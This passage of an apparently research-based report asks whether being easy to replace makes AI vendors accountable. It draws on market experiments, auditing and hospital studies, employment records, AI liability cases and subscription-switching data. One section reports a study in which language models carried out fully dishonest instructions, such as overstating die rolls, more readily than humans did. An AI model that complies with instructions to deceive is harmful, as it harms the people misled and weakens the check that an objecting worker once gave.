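| Liability | Competition and reputation | 98% | impossible | 96% |

With no protection, competition brought in many more buyers but didn't get them better treatment. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the safe reading is only that competition didn't help. Prices probably explain much of this. Among sellers who made a sale, the average price of the expensive treatment fell from 7.28 points to 5.73, less than the 6 points it cost to provide. An honest seller therefore typically lost 0.27 points on a buyer with a serious problem and earned 1.19 on a buyer with a minor one. That averaged about half a point per buyer, compared with about 2 points when the computer paired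 buyers and sellers at random.

Competition failed here but succeeded in the trust games. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may have done much less in their market because dishonest sellers often went undetected. Buyers learned whether they had done well or badly in each round, as they did in the trust games, but a seller who always supplied the cheap treatment still fixed the problem for half of its buyers, who saw nothing wrong. Faults in AI systems can go unnoticed in the same way. A system that ignores a disability record handles everyone without a disability correctly. If it gets one case in a hundred wrong, a deployer who checks 100 random decisions has a 37% chance of finding no error.

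Reputation without competition also had a worrying effect, making buyers more trusting without making sellers more trustworthy. When buyers with no other protection could recognise sellers, the share who traded rose from 45% to 63%, while undertreatment stayed about the same (53% before, 56% after). These buyers earned an average of 0.75 points a round, less than half of what they would have earned by staying out of the market. A deployer that is reassured that it could always drop its vendor may be making a similar mistake.

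Competition did better when buyers could check what they had received. It raised efficiency from 16% to 34%, and competition and reputation together cut the share of buyers with serious problems who were undertreated from 60% to 36%. Both changes were statistically significant. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a deployer that can confirm which model handled each case but not whether that model was good enough.

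Liability had by far the largest effect, but the experiment enforced it perfectly. The software removed the seller's option of leaving a problem unfixed, so nobody had to notice a failure, prove it or hire a lawyer. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets, because a court has to be able to verify the outcome, which may depend partly on what the customer did. Their result shows how valuable a guarantee of adequate quality would be, but not that suing an AI vendor would provide one.

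Adding competition to liability also helped buyers, whose earnings rose from 2.12 points a round to 4.56. Sellers' earnings fell to 1.23, below the 1.6 they could have earned by not trading. In a real market, some sellers would presumably have closed or looked for ways to avoid liability.

In the version with no protection and random pairs, 27% of sellers supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although nothing rewarded them for it. Some suppliers behave well without any threat, and any account of the effects of replaceability has to include its effect on them.

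### When someone else bears the harm

In all of these markets, the person who chose the seller was also the person who suffered from a bad one. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) separated these roles in three laboratory experiments. Participants repeatedly either decided for themselves how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

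An agent who gave a lot away cost its client money, and the client could pick another agent in the next round, so nobody had to order agents to be mean. From the client's point of view, market discipline worked, because agents learned what clients wanted and supplied it. The client also never had to take the money from the recipient personally. Hamman and colleagues suggest that avoiding direct responsibility is one reason people hire agents.

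The experiment is uncomfortably similar to the benefits office, but the two differ in important ways. A claimant has a legal right to her benefit and can appeal, while the recipients in the experiment were entitled to nothing. The clients in the experiment also kept every dollar that the agent withheld, whereas a manager in a benefits office doesn't keep the money, though the office's budget might gain.

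Later experiments complicate the result. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), participants could choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Perhaps the most selfish participants saw no need for an agent. The original finding could still hold, but handing a decision to someone else doesn't reliably hurt the recipient. The harm in the earlier experiments probably came from the agents' need to attract clients. Even this is uncertain, because Szymczak (2026) paid agents a flat wage under contracts that nobody could enforce, and on average those agents took money from a third party instead of giving any. The terms of the contract still affected how the agents treated the third party.

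Outside the laboratory, vehicle-emissions testing has the same structure. The car's owner chooses the test station and wants to pass, while other people breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The number of competitors was not random, and areas with many stations may differ in other ways, such as having newer cars. Such differences are a less likely explanation for the finding about lost customers, which directly shows the pressure on an honest station.

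Inspectors also seem to have manipulated the results. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found an abrupt break in the distribution of test results at the legal limit. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars that the change should have put at risk of failing passed straight away.

Unlike these car owners, most deployers don't want the harmful outcome, though they may not care about it or know of it. They are more like new-car buyers, who want power and a low price and never measure the exhaust. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared carmakers' actual emissions with the standards they had to meet. The study did not rely on laboratory tests, which Volkswagen's cars could recognise and behave differently in. The researchers measured competition both by a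 carmaker's market share and by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead, and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. Buyers had not asked carmakers to cheat, but rewarding what cheating made possible was apparently enough to encourage it.

The most convincing field evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants must have their pollution audited and normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that kept this system for some plants and gave others randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund. Auditors chosen by the plants systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully and gave far fewer plants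 a false report of compliance. The plants with assigned auditors then cut their pollution.

Because the plants in the two groups differed only by chance, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of busy and quiet districts. But it does not isolate the effect of taking away the plant's power to replace its auditor, because the reform also included repeat measurements to check the auditors' work and, later, extra pay for accuracy. Either change might have made auditors more honest even if plants had still chosen them.

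The obvious parallel in AI is a vendor or deployer that chooses and pays the company testing its system. That tester is easy to replace, and the customer has a reason to replace it if the report is unfavorable. The parallel is looser for the vendor of the system itself, since a benefits office doesn't set out to buy a system that wrongly refuses claims. Still, the Gujarat experiment suggests letting someone who represents the people harmed choose the supplier, a remedy that more competition would not provide.

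### "If I don't, someone else will"

Being easy to replace may also affect what suppliers are willing to do, whatever their customers want. An engineer who thinks a system is unfit for deciding benefit claims might refuse to sell it to the benefits office, but refusing may seem pointless if a rival will soon sell the office something similar.

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested how markets affect moral decisions by offering participants money to let a laboratory mouse die. When people decided alone, 45.9% accepted €10. In a market with several buyers and sellers, 75.9% were willing to trade at that price. For goods with no moral significance, market and individual decisions differed much less. Falk and Szech suggested that people accepted such trades more readily in markets because traders share the guilt, see others breaking the norm, and can tell themselves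 that someone else will make the deal if they don't.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called the experiment's conclusion unfounded and argued that the data support the opposite one. Falk and Szech (2015) replied in *Institutions and morals*. Separately, people in the market had several rounds in which to trade, while those deciding alone chose once, and repeatedly having to turn down the money might wear people down even without a market. The market also differed from the individual decision in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in people's choices comes from the excuse.

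Bartling and Özdemir (2017), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied by itself the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. They compared how people behaved when another participant could take a selfish action in their place with how they behaved when nobody could. People used the excuse only when no clear social norm condemned the action.

If this holds for AI vendors, the excuse should be weak where everyone agrees what is wrong, as with knowingly selling a system that refuses disabled people the benefits they are owed. It should be stronger where there is no settled norm, such as on how much testing is enough before a release, or whether to sell to an office that has nobody to check the system's decisions. Vendors can easily find a reason to do what their rivals do on these questions.

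The excuse would also be true more often in AI than it was in the laboratory. Each person in Falk and Szech's market could trade at most once, which limited how many refused deals the remaining traders could take over. A software vendor can take on a rival's customers at little extra cost apart from computing power. The more interchangeable vendors are, the less any one of them can protect people by refusing a sale. This might matter most for vendors like the honest 27% in the credence-goods market, who would have behaved well without any threat.

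### English hospitals before and after 2006

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried competition between hospitals twice, with different rules and apparently opposite results.

In the 1990s local health agencies bought treatment on patients' behalf and negotiated prices with hospitals, but had little information about quality. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) measured quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died. In the 2003 working paper of the same title, Propper and colleagues measured competition by the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive and used changes in government policy. Ministers introduced competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it.

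Hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates and shorter waiting times. Propper and colleagues conclude that these hospitals cut back on quality that nobody was measuring. A purchasing agency could easily see waiting times, but not a slightly higher risk of death. The harm was probably modest, since in a related analysis of the same market, going from an area with little competition to one with a lot raised the death rate by only about a fifth of its usual variation.

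Under the 2006 reforms, hospitals received a fixed price for each treatment, and every patient had to be offered a choice of five hospitals, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010) studied 162 hospitals with a total of about 11 million discharges a year. They found that, this time, patients in areas where competition was more feasible were less likely to die. These patients also went home sooner, and treating them cost no more.

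Gaynor suggested in 2004 that the price rule determines the outcome, because hospitals that cannot compete on price have to compete on quality. That fits the laboratory result in which sellers supplied the best quality at a fixed price. But the reform also let patients choose their hospital, whereas before 2006 an agency chose and the patient bore the consequences. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. This matters for AI because a regulator could conceivably set a minimum price, but claimants will never choose the benefits office's software.

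Evidence from emissions testing suggests that fixing prices is not enough to make competition improve quality. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* argues that competition is especially likely to encourage illegal leniency where price competition is restricted. When prices are fixed, suppliers compete on whatever else their customers value, which is survival for patients but a passing result for the owner of an old car.

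The hospital results also call for caution. People having a heart attack seldom choose their hospital, so the death rate in the 1990s study is a stand-in for how well the hospital was run. Results from elsewhere are mixed. Colla and colleagues (2014) found that competition reduced deaths from heart attacks, had no effect on emergency readmissions after hip and knee replacements, and made care worse for dementia patients. Berta and colleagues (2016) found no effect on quality in Italy. Chou and colleagues (2014), who came closest to testing the role of information, found that after report cards on the quality of heart-bypass surgery became public, deaths among the more severely ill patients fell in the more competitive areas.

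The NHS of the 1990s is probably the closest of these settings to a public office buying AI. An organisation bought on behalf of other people, and it could see price and speed but hardly see the rare serious failures. If AI vendors respond as the hospitals did, easier switching will make their systems cheaper and faster, but the errors that only claimants notice may become slightly more common.

### Which of these markets AI resembles

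The table classifies the studies by the two distinctions. The last column describes what happened to the people who bore the harm when suppliers had to compete for customers.

| Setting | Could the customer judge quality? | Who bore the harm? | Result of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust games (Huck and colleagues) | Yes | The customer | Much better |
| Credence goods, no protection (Dulleck and colleagues) | Only in part | The customer | No better |
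| Credence goods with verifiability | More fully | The customer | Somewhat better |
| Agents dividing money (Hamman and colleagues) | Yes | A recipient | Worse than without agents |
| Trading the lives of mice (Falk and Szech) | Yes | A mouse | Worse, but disputed |
| Emissions test stations (Bennett and colleagues) | Yes | The public | Worse |
| Carmakers (Kellogg Insight) | Not emissions | The public | Worse |
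| Pollution auditors (Duflo and colleagues) | Yes | The public | Better once plants lost the choice |
| NHS in the 1990s (Propper and colleagues) | Waiting times, but not death rates | Patients, while agencies chose | Slightly worse |
| NHS after 2006 (Gaynor and colleagues) | In part | Patients, who could choose | Better |

Who bears the harm predicts the direction of competition's effect better than whether the customer can judge quality. Competition clearly helped only where the people at risk chose the supplier. In those cases, better information generally meant a larger benefit. Where the harm fell on outsiders, better information didn't protect them and may have made things worse. A car owner who knows which station is lenient goes there, and a benefits office that saves money on refusals could likewise use published error rates to choose a system that wrongly refuses more people.

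Many deployers bear part of the harm themselves. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour, the patient is harmed, but the hospital that bought the system may also face a lawsuit, regulatory action or critical local press coverage. As the hospital's share of the harm grows, it should behave more like a buyer in the trust games. None of the studies varied the customer's share of the harm, so it is unknown how large that share must be to have this effect.

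The experiments also leave out complaints. Buyers in the trust games and the credence-goods market could buy, choose someone else where the rules allowed it, or stay out. They could not tell a seller what had gone wrong, ask for an explanation or demand a remedy, and buyers who had already been treated badly got nothing when a later buyer went elsewhere. The laboratory evidence in favour of replaceability is therefore about leaving, and does not show whether customers who could leave easily would complain first or whether sellers would listen.

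## What dismissal and employer liability do, and what is left when AI does the work

Employment looks like a better model of accountability than switching suppliers, because an employee has a supervisor, has to explain her mistakes and can lose her job over them, while a customer can leave a bad supplier without anyone explaining what went wrong. The comparison helps only if employment works about as well as people assume, and two large American studies that followed workers from job to job suggest that dismissal removes fewer offenders than one might expect and that some of those who lose their jobs cause the same trouble for their next employer.

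### What keeps a caseworker's work in check

Employment-based accountability means the duties, supervision, sanctions and employer liability that apply to an employee's work. The caseworker in the benefits office has a supervisor, must explain her decisions, and faces sanctions ranging from a warning or closer checks to dismissal. If she loses her job, the next employer may learn about her record by asking for a reference or, in some occupations, consulting a register. Police officers and stockbrokers, though not usually caseworkers, also need a licence, and without it no employer can hire them for that work. Under vicarious liability, the caseworker's employer also pays for wrongs she commits at work.

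Vicarious liability gives the employer a reason to prevent its employees' errors. A caseworker could seldom pay for the harm she causes, but her office usually can. The office has to pay even if it chose and trained her carefully, so it saves money whenever supervision prevents an error.

Employer liability depends on who counts as an employee. As Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*, the usual American test is whether the employer has the right to control how a worker does the job, even if it rarely uses that right. An organisation is generally not liable in the same way for an independent contractor, who decides how to do the job. A software vendor looks more like a contractor than an employee, so when an office buys a system, employer liability may no longer cover the work the system does.

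### What happens after misconduct

In theory, dismissal deters people only if they have something to lose. Cappelli and Chauvin tested this in *An Interplant Test of the Efficiency Wage Hypothesis* (1991) by comparing plants in the same company, which removes many of the differences between employers that confuse other tests. Disciplinary dismissals were rarer at plants that paid a larger premium over other jobs, and also where workers would have struggled to find another job. Both results fit Shapiro and Stiglitz's model. However, plants that pay well or recruit where jobs are scarce can also choose better applicants, so fear of dismissal may explain only part of the difference.

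The best evidence on what happens afterwards comes from financial advisers and police officers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used the public register of FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted an event as misconduct only if it fell into one of six categories, such as a customer complaint that was settled or a regulator's final ruling against the adviser. About 7% of advisers had a record of such misconduct.

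Grunwald and Rappaport, in *The Wandering Officer* (2020), followed 98,000 full-time police officers in Florida over about thirty years. They had less detail on what each officer had done but could distinguish firings from voluntary departures. The comparison groups in the table are advisers with no misconduct that year and officers no agency had ever fired.

| Outcome | After misconduct (advisers) or a firing (officers) | Comparison group |
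|---|---|---|
| Advisers who left their firm within a year | 48% | 19% |
| Departing advisers who found another job in the industry within a year | 44% | 52% |
| Advisers who left the industry | 27% | 9% |
| Departing officers who found new police work in Florida | 17% | 39% |
| Rehired officers whom the new agency later fired | 18.4% | 8.7% |
| Rehired officers whom the new agency later fired for misconduct | 13.8% | 6.6% |

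Individual advisory firms are fairly strict. The gap in departures between advisers with and without misconduct is about as large when Egan and colleagues compare advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Advisers whose misconduct cost more in damages were also more likely to leave. The industry as a whole is much more lenient, since nearly three-quarters of the advisers with misconduct were still in it a year later, at either their old firm or a new one. Those who moved, however, spent longer out of work and ended up at firms that paid less.

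Many of them also offended again. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct in a given year. The risk was 11% one year after an offence and still 1.5% after nine years, compared with 0.6% for advisers in general. Between a quarter and a third of advisers with a record had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues calculate that only about 2% would have been repeat offenders if offences happened at random.

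The register is public, so the next employer could look up a candidate's whole history, whereas in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model it learns nothing from a dismissal. Even so, the rehiring rate fell by only eight percentage points. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms in effect specialise in misconduct. The firms that hired past offenders already employed more of them and were less likely to fire anyone for a new offence. Misconduct was also more common at firms serving ordinary retail customers and in counties with older and less educated populations, where customers may not know that the register exists. They call this last evidence only suggestive. An AI vendor that careful deployers have dropped could likewise end up serving deployers that never check its record.

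Licensing did not close the gap either. FINRA suspended or barred roughly 700 advisers in 2015. About 640,000 advisers were registered, and 0.6% of them, or about 3,800, acquire a new misconduct record in a typical year. That is fewer than one suspension or bar for every five new cases.

In Florida, a police agency must look into an applicant's earlier police jobs and why they ended. The state can also withdraw an officer's certificate, which bars the officer from every agency in Florida. Fired officers found police work less than half as often as other departing officers. That gap probably overstates the effect of an officer's record, because many officers who leave voluntarily already have another job, and nobody knows how many fired officers applied for new jobs. Even so, in an average year about 1,100 previously fired officers, or 3% of all officers, were working for another Florida agency.

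These rehired officers were about twice as likely as other experienced hires to lose the new job. The difference shrinks only a little when Grunwald and Rappaport compare them with officers whom other agencies within 50 miles hired within 90 days. In that comparison, 18.6% of the rehired officers lost the new job, against 10.8% of the others. Their new agencies may have watched them more closely, which would inflate the first figure, but Grunwald and Rappaport doubt this is the main explanation.

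Agencies sometimes hire fired officers because they don't check their records. Police in Cleveland, Ohio, hired Timothy Loehmann without reviewing his file from a previous department, which had let him resign after a "dangerous loss of composure" during firearms training. He later shot and killed twelve-year-old Tamir Rice. A national index lists officers who have lost their certificates, but its coverage is patchy. Fired officers also tend to move to smaller agencies with tighter budgets, where hiring an experienced officer saves the cost of police academy. These agencies may also have no better applicants.

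Grunwald and Rappaport also suspect that agencies give the harm less weight because they don't pay for it. Legal immunities block many claims, courts rarely hold a city liable for bad hiring, and in some places the compensation comes from the general treasury instead of the police budget. If they are right, employer liability does little good when the money doesn't come out of the budget of the person who made the hire. The same could happen if a government pays for a benefits office's mistakes out of central funds.

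The two studies show that dismissal mainly protects the employer that carries it out. Other people benefit only if the next employer learns of the misconduct and objects to it. Neither study shows how much misconduct the fear of dismissal prevents, because people who behave well out of fear never appear in the records.

### Dismissal can also discourage warnings

Fear of dismissal makes a worker careful to avoid whatever her employer dislikes, which may include reporting the employer's own faults. The better her job is compared with the alternatives, the more she could lose by reporting a fault.

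On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

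These accounts don't show who is right. A company has good reasons to punish leaks of sensitive information, but it can also use a rule against leaks to punish a critic. Colleagues who can't tell which happened may say less to outsiders either way.

That matters to deployers because a vendor's staff are likely to know about some faults before any customer does. Being easy to replace may make the problem worse. If customers can leave within days of hearing about a fault, the vendor has more reason to fix it, but also more reason to keep its staff quiet until it is fixed.

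### Which parts survive

Suppose the benefits office buys an AI system that decides 5,000 claims a day. To keep checking one decision in twenty, as a supervisor used to, the office would have to review 250 a day, which at 15 minutes each would take about eight people working full-time. Stanford Law School's essay uses the term "accountability elasticity" for how far an institution's capacity to explain, intervene and correct grows as its output grows. An office that keeps its one supervisor and lets the sample shrink has an elasticity close to zero.

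But software makes another kind of supervision easier. Before the system decides a real claim, the office can run a thousand invented ones through it, half of them with a disability on file, and it can repeat the test after every update, which it could never do with a caseworker. The office also learns more from each error it finds in a sample, since the system has probably made the same error on every similar file. So the office can still supervise, provided someone there has the time and knowledge to design the tests.

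The duty to explain is harder to preserve. A caseworker's account of her decision may be self-serving, but she can point to the rule she applied. When an office buys an AI system, part of the rule is in the vendor's model, and part may be in prompts that the office's own staff have written. *Redrawing the AI Map* calls the problem with such prompts "rule debt". A line in a prompt about when to pass a claim to a human can work as office policy, although it has no owner, version history or test record. The office can fix this by treating its prompts as it treats its manual, but it can't do the same for the vendor's model.

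Graded sanctions partly carry over from employees to AI systems. The office can switch off a feature, change the settings or require a person to approve every refusal. These measures don't deter the system, because it has nothing to lose, and the only equivalent of dismissal is cancelling the contract.

A record of past mistakes would probably be more useful for AI models than it is for people, because an adviser may reform, while an unchanged model will tend to repeat a mistake when given the same kind of file. The record would have to name the version as well as the company, since a vendor's next model may have little in common with the last. But nothing as complete as FINRA's register seems to exist for AI vendors, and they generally don't need a licence to sell a system that sorts job applicants or decides benefit claims. When a deployer cancels a contract without publicity, the next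 customer may know less about the vendor than a Florida police chief knows about an applicant.

Some employees also refuse to do what they think is wrong, a safeguard that no list of formal duties includes. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to this safeguard when people delegate to a machine, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people could earn more by overstating their die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead told a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy and let it report the rolls, only 12% to 16% were honest.

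A vague goal seems to have made cheating easier because nobody had to ask for a lie. In other studies, participants wrote instructions for either a human or a language model. They did not always ask the AI for more cheating, but it was far more likely than the human to carry out a fully dishonest instruction. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The stakes were small and the models are now several generations old, so current systems may refuse more often.

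In the benefits office, a manager who wants to save money could ask for fewer approvals without writing down an unlawful rule. If twenty caseworkers handle the claims, one of them might object or call a lawyer. If the office buys an AI system to do the work, whether the system objects depends largely on how it was trained by the vendor, whose customer is the manager.

### Who pays when the system is wrong

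Strictly speaking, vicarious liability can't apply to software, because the law does not treat software as a person who can commit a wrong. A harmed person can still hold the deployer directly responsible. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, involved a passenger who had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

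Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows how simple a claim against a deployer can be. Moffatt had a screenshot, and another page of the same website contradicted the chatbot. He didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot or why it went wrong, so no vendor had to explain the error.

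The ruling also gave customers slightly weaker protection than vicarious liability would. If a careless employee had misled Moffatt, the airline would have been liable however well it had trained her. With the chatbot, the tribunal asked whether the airline itself had taken reasonable care, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might escape liability for a mistake that cost the customer just as much.

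*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns whether the vendor can be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

American employment discrimination law covers employers and their agents. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), a court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make it their agent. The judge contrasted this with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by birthdate and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, the judge reasoned,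 because it takes no part in the decision. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

That ruling, in July 2024, dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. Those claims allege that the software disadvantaged a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claims to go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Chang notes that this could be the largest such action ever, because Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period.

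Workday is still contesting the legal basis of the age claims. In January 2026, HR Dive reports, the company argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held the same. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case list, Workday failed to remove the claims under California law in June 2026, and in July the judge refused to let it appeal immediately on the age question. The collective was still provisional at that point and the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, and the agency theory has only passed an early test, in which the judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true.

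The agency theory is hard to apply to Workday because an agent works under the control of the party that appointed it, and employers can't see how Workday's software reaches its scores. Chang, who favours vendor liability, replies that the right to control is enough, and that employers keep this right because they can override decisions, audit the results, turn features off or end the contract. On this reasoning, an employer's freedom to drop its vendor helps make the vendor legally accountable to the applicants its software rejects. But the power to end a contract can't be enough by itself to make a supplier an agent, because customers have that power over almost any supplier, and most suppliers aren't agents.

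Chang therefore adds a second test, based on how much weight the vendor's output carries in the decision. Under this test, a vendor that supplies a database of candidates without scoring them is not an agent, but one that only recommends candidates is an agent if recruiters almost never overrule it. How often they overrule it could be hard to prove, because that requires evidence of how thousands of recruiters behave. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026 against a vendor whose software only makes recommendations, the plaintiffs avoided this problem by relying on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people rights to see and dispute certain reports about them. If that works, it would restore some of the duty to explain without requiring proof that the vendor was an agent.

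Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer. Chang finds no agency relationship between the developer and an employer that uses such a model, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer. Only the employer is liable. An employer that replaces its vendor with an open-weight model may therefore leave a rejected applicant with one defendant instead of two.

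The law is clearer in California, where regulations from October 2025 define an employer's agent to include someone who carries out the employer's traditional functions through an automated system. Elsewhere, much depends on private lawsuits. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law took down its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025, and that April an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Neither step changed the statutes. When both the vendor and the employer are liable, the indemnities in their contract largely determine how they split the cost.

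All of this helps job applicants, because the employment statutes happen to mention agents. If a benefits system wrongly refuses a disabled woman, she can appeal to the benefits office or sue it, but she would need a different law to hold the vendor liable, and there may not be one.

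## How often AI customers switch, why, and what it costs them

Where the law gives a harmed person no claim against the vendor, the vendor's incentive to fix a harmful system depends largely on whether it fears losing customers. In the worked example on repairs, that fear depended on how many clients leave, how much profit the vendor loses with each, and how many would have left anyway. Those numbers were invented, but payment records, usage logs and surveys now provide some real ones. Consumers switch often, and many software developers can switch in seconds. Companies that have built a model into a working product find switching slower and more expensive than they expected. Hardly any of this evidence records why a customer left.

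### Consumers who pay by card

The largest study of paying customers is *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026). It uses US credit and debit card records from January 2021 to April 2026, which cover 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions. Each record shows the date, amount and recipient of a payment, with anonymous codes for the card and its owner. These codes make it possible to see when the same person stops paying one vendor and starts paying another. The study tracks payments to OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok).

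*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) uses records from the payments company Fiserv. The main analysis includes only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, so that the data are more likely to include that person's main card. This leaves 82 million people. Vincent Yao, one of the four authors, is a paid consultant to Fiserv and states that the company did not direct the study's design, analysis or publication.

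In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of the four vendors, nearly all on plans costing $30 a month or less. Depending on the vendor, between 20% and 45% of paying customers were still paying it a year later. According to *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI kept about 77% of new subscribers after one month and 45% after a year. Over a year, xAI kept about 33%, Anthropic about 30%, and Google the fewest. Netflix and Spotify each keep nearly 70%.

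As in the worked example, turnover this high reduces what a vendor loses by driving a customer away. At the example's 10% discount rate, each customer is worth only about a year and a half of profit margin if 55% of customers leave every year anyway, as the OpenAI figure suggests, and about 13 months if 80% do.

Those figures are too low for established customers, because many people quit almost immediately. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses the emailed receipts of a panel of US consumers. Of those who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025, 80.4% were still subscribers six months later. If they go on leaving at that rate, about 65% will remain after a year, and each is worth a little over two years of margin. (The panel may miss some cancellations, so true retention could be lower.)

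The margin is probably thin, because consumers are very sensitive to price. 凤凰网 reports that Egan and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of about −4.6, so a 1% price rise would lose about 4.6% of paying customers. In textbook theory, a vendor that sets its price to maximise profit then earns a margin of 1/4.6, or about 22% of the price, which is a little over $4 a month on a $20 plan. AI vendors may accept less in order to grow, but on these rough figures an established subscriber is worth a little over $100. Losing a million subscribers over a scandal would therefore cost the vendor more than $100 million, while losing a few thousand over harm to strangers would cost it only a few hundred thousand dollars.

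The timing suggests that these customers switch to get better models. In a month when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, the share of users who move to that company from another vendor or resubscribe rises by about 25%, and the effect is nearly as large the month after. Egan and colleagues also built a statistical model of demand to find out why some people pay for two services at once. A strong liking for AI explains this better than the idea that each service makes the other more useful. People vary greatly in how much they want AI, but much less in which vendor they prefer.

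Card records don't show why people switch, though. The data run past the March 2026 boycott of ChatGPT, and the share of consumers paying Anthropic grew in the months before April. But new models came out in the same period, so we can't tell from the payments whether people chose Anthropic in protest or because they preferred a better product. The study also leaves out people who use a free version or whose employer pays. These omissions matter more for some vendors than others, since consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but about 20% of Anthropic's.

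### Loyal to AI, less so to a vendor

A large American bank has published figures that seem to contradict all this. The April edition of PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026), which draws on the card spending of the bank's own customers, describes AI subscriptions as "getting stickier". By March 2026 the average subscribing household had paid for 6.7 months in a row, up from 6.3 a year earlier and 4.9 in March 2024. (In February PNC had put the January average at 7.5 months, so the trend is more reliable than the level.)

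The two sets of figures probably measure different things. PNC appears to count payments to any AI service. Someone who pays for ChatGPT for six months and then Claude for six months is a lost customer for OpenAI in the data of Egan and colleagues, but a continuous subscriber for a year in PNC's. PNC also averages only over households that are still subscribing, so someone who tried a chatbot for one month and quit soon drops out of the average, whereas a retention rate keeps counting her as a loss. The longest possible unbroken subscription also grows every year, because these products have existed only since late 2022. So both sets of figures can be right, and people are becoming more attached to AI while remaining fairly indifferent to which company provides it.

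That combination is good for market discipline. A customer who sees three close substitutes for ChatGPT can easily leave, and so would put up with much less than one who thinks the only alternative is giving up AI altogether.

Multihoming, or using several vendors at once, should make leaving easier still. In YipitData's panel, about 6% of ChatGPT subscribers also paid for Claude, and 72.5% of these kept ChatGPT for six months, compared with 80.4% of the others. The second subscription may not be the cause, since these customers may already have been thinking of leaving. In *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), the lawyer Jonathan Gropper says that advanced users carry several subscriptions and use each model for its strengths. Egan and colleagues agree that this is common but find that it has declined as the vendors' abilities have converged. Customers have less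 reason to pay for two services when either one can do everything they need.

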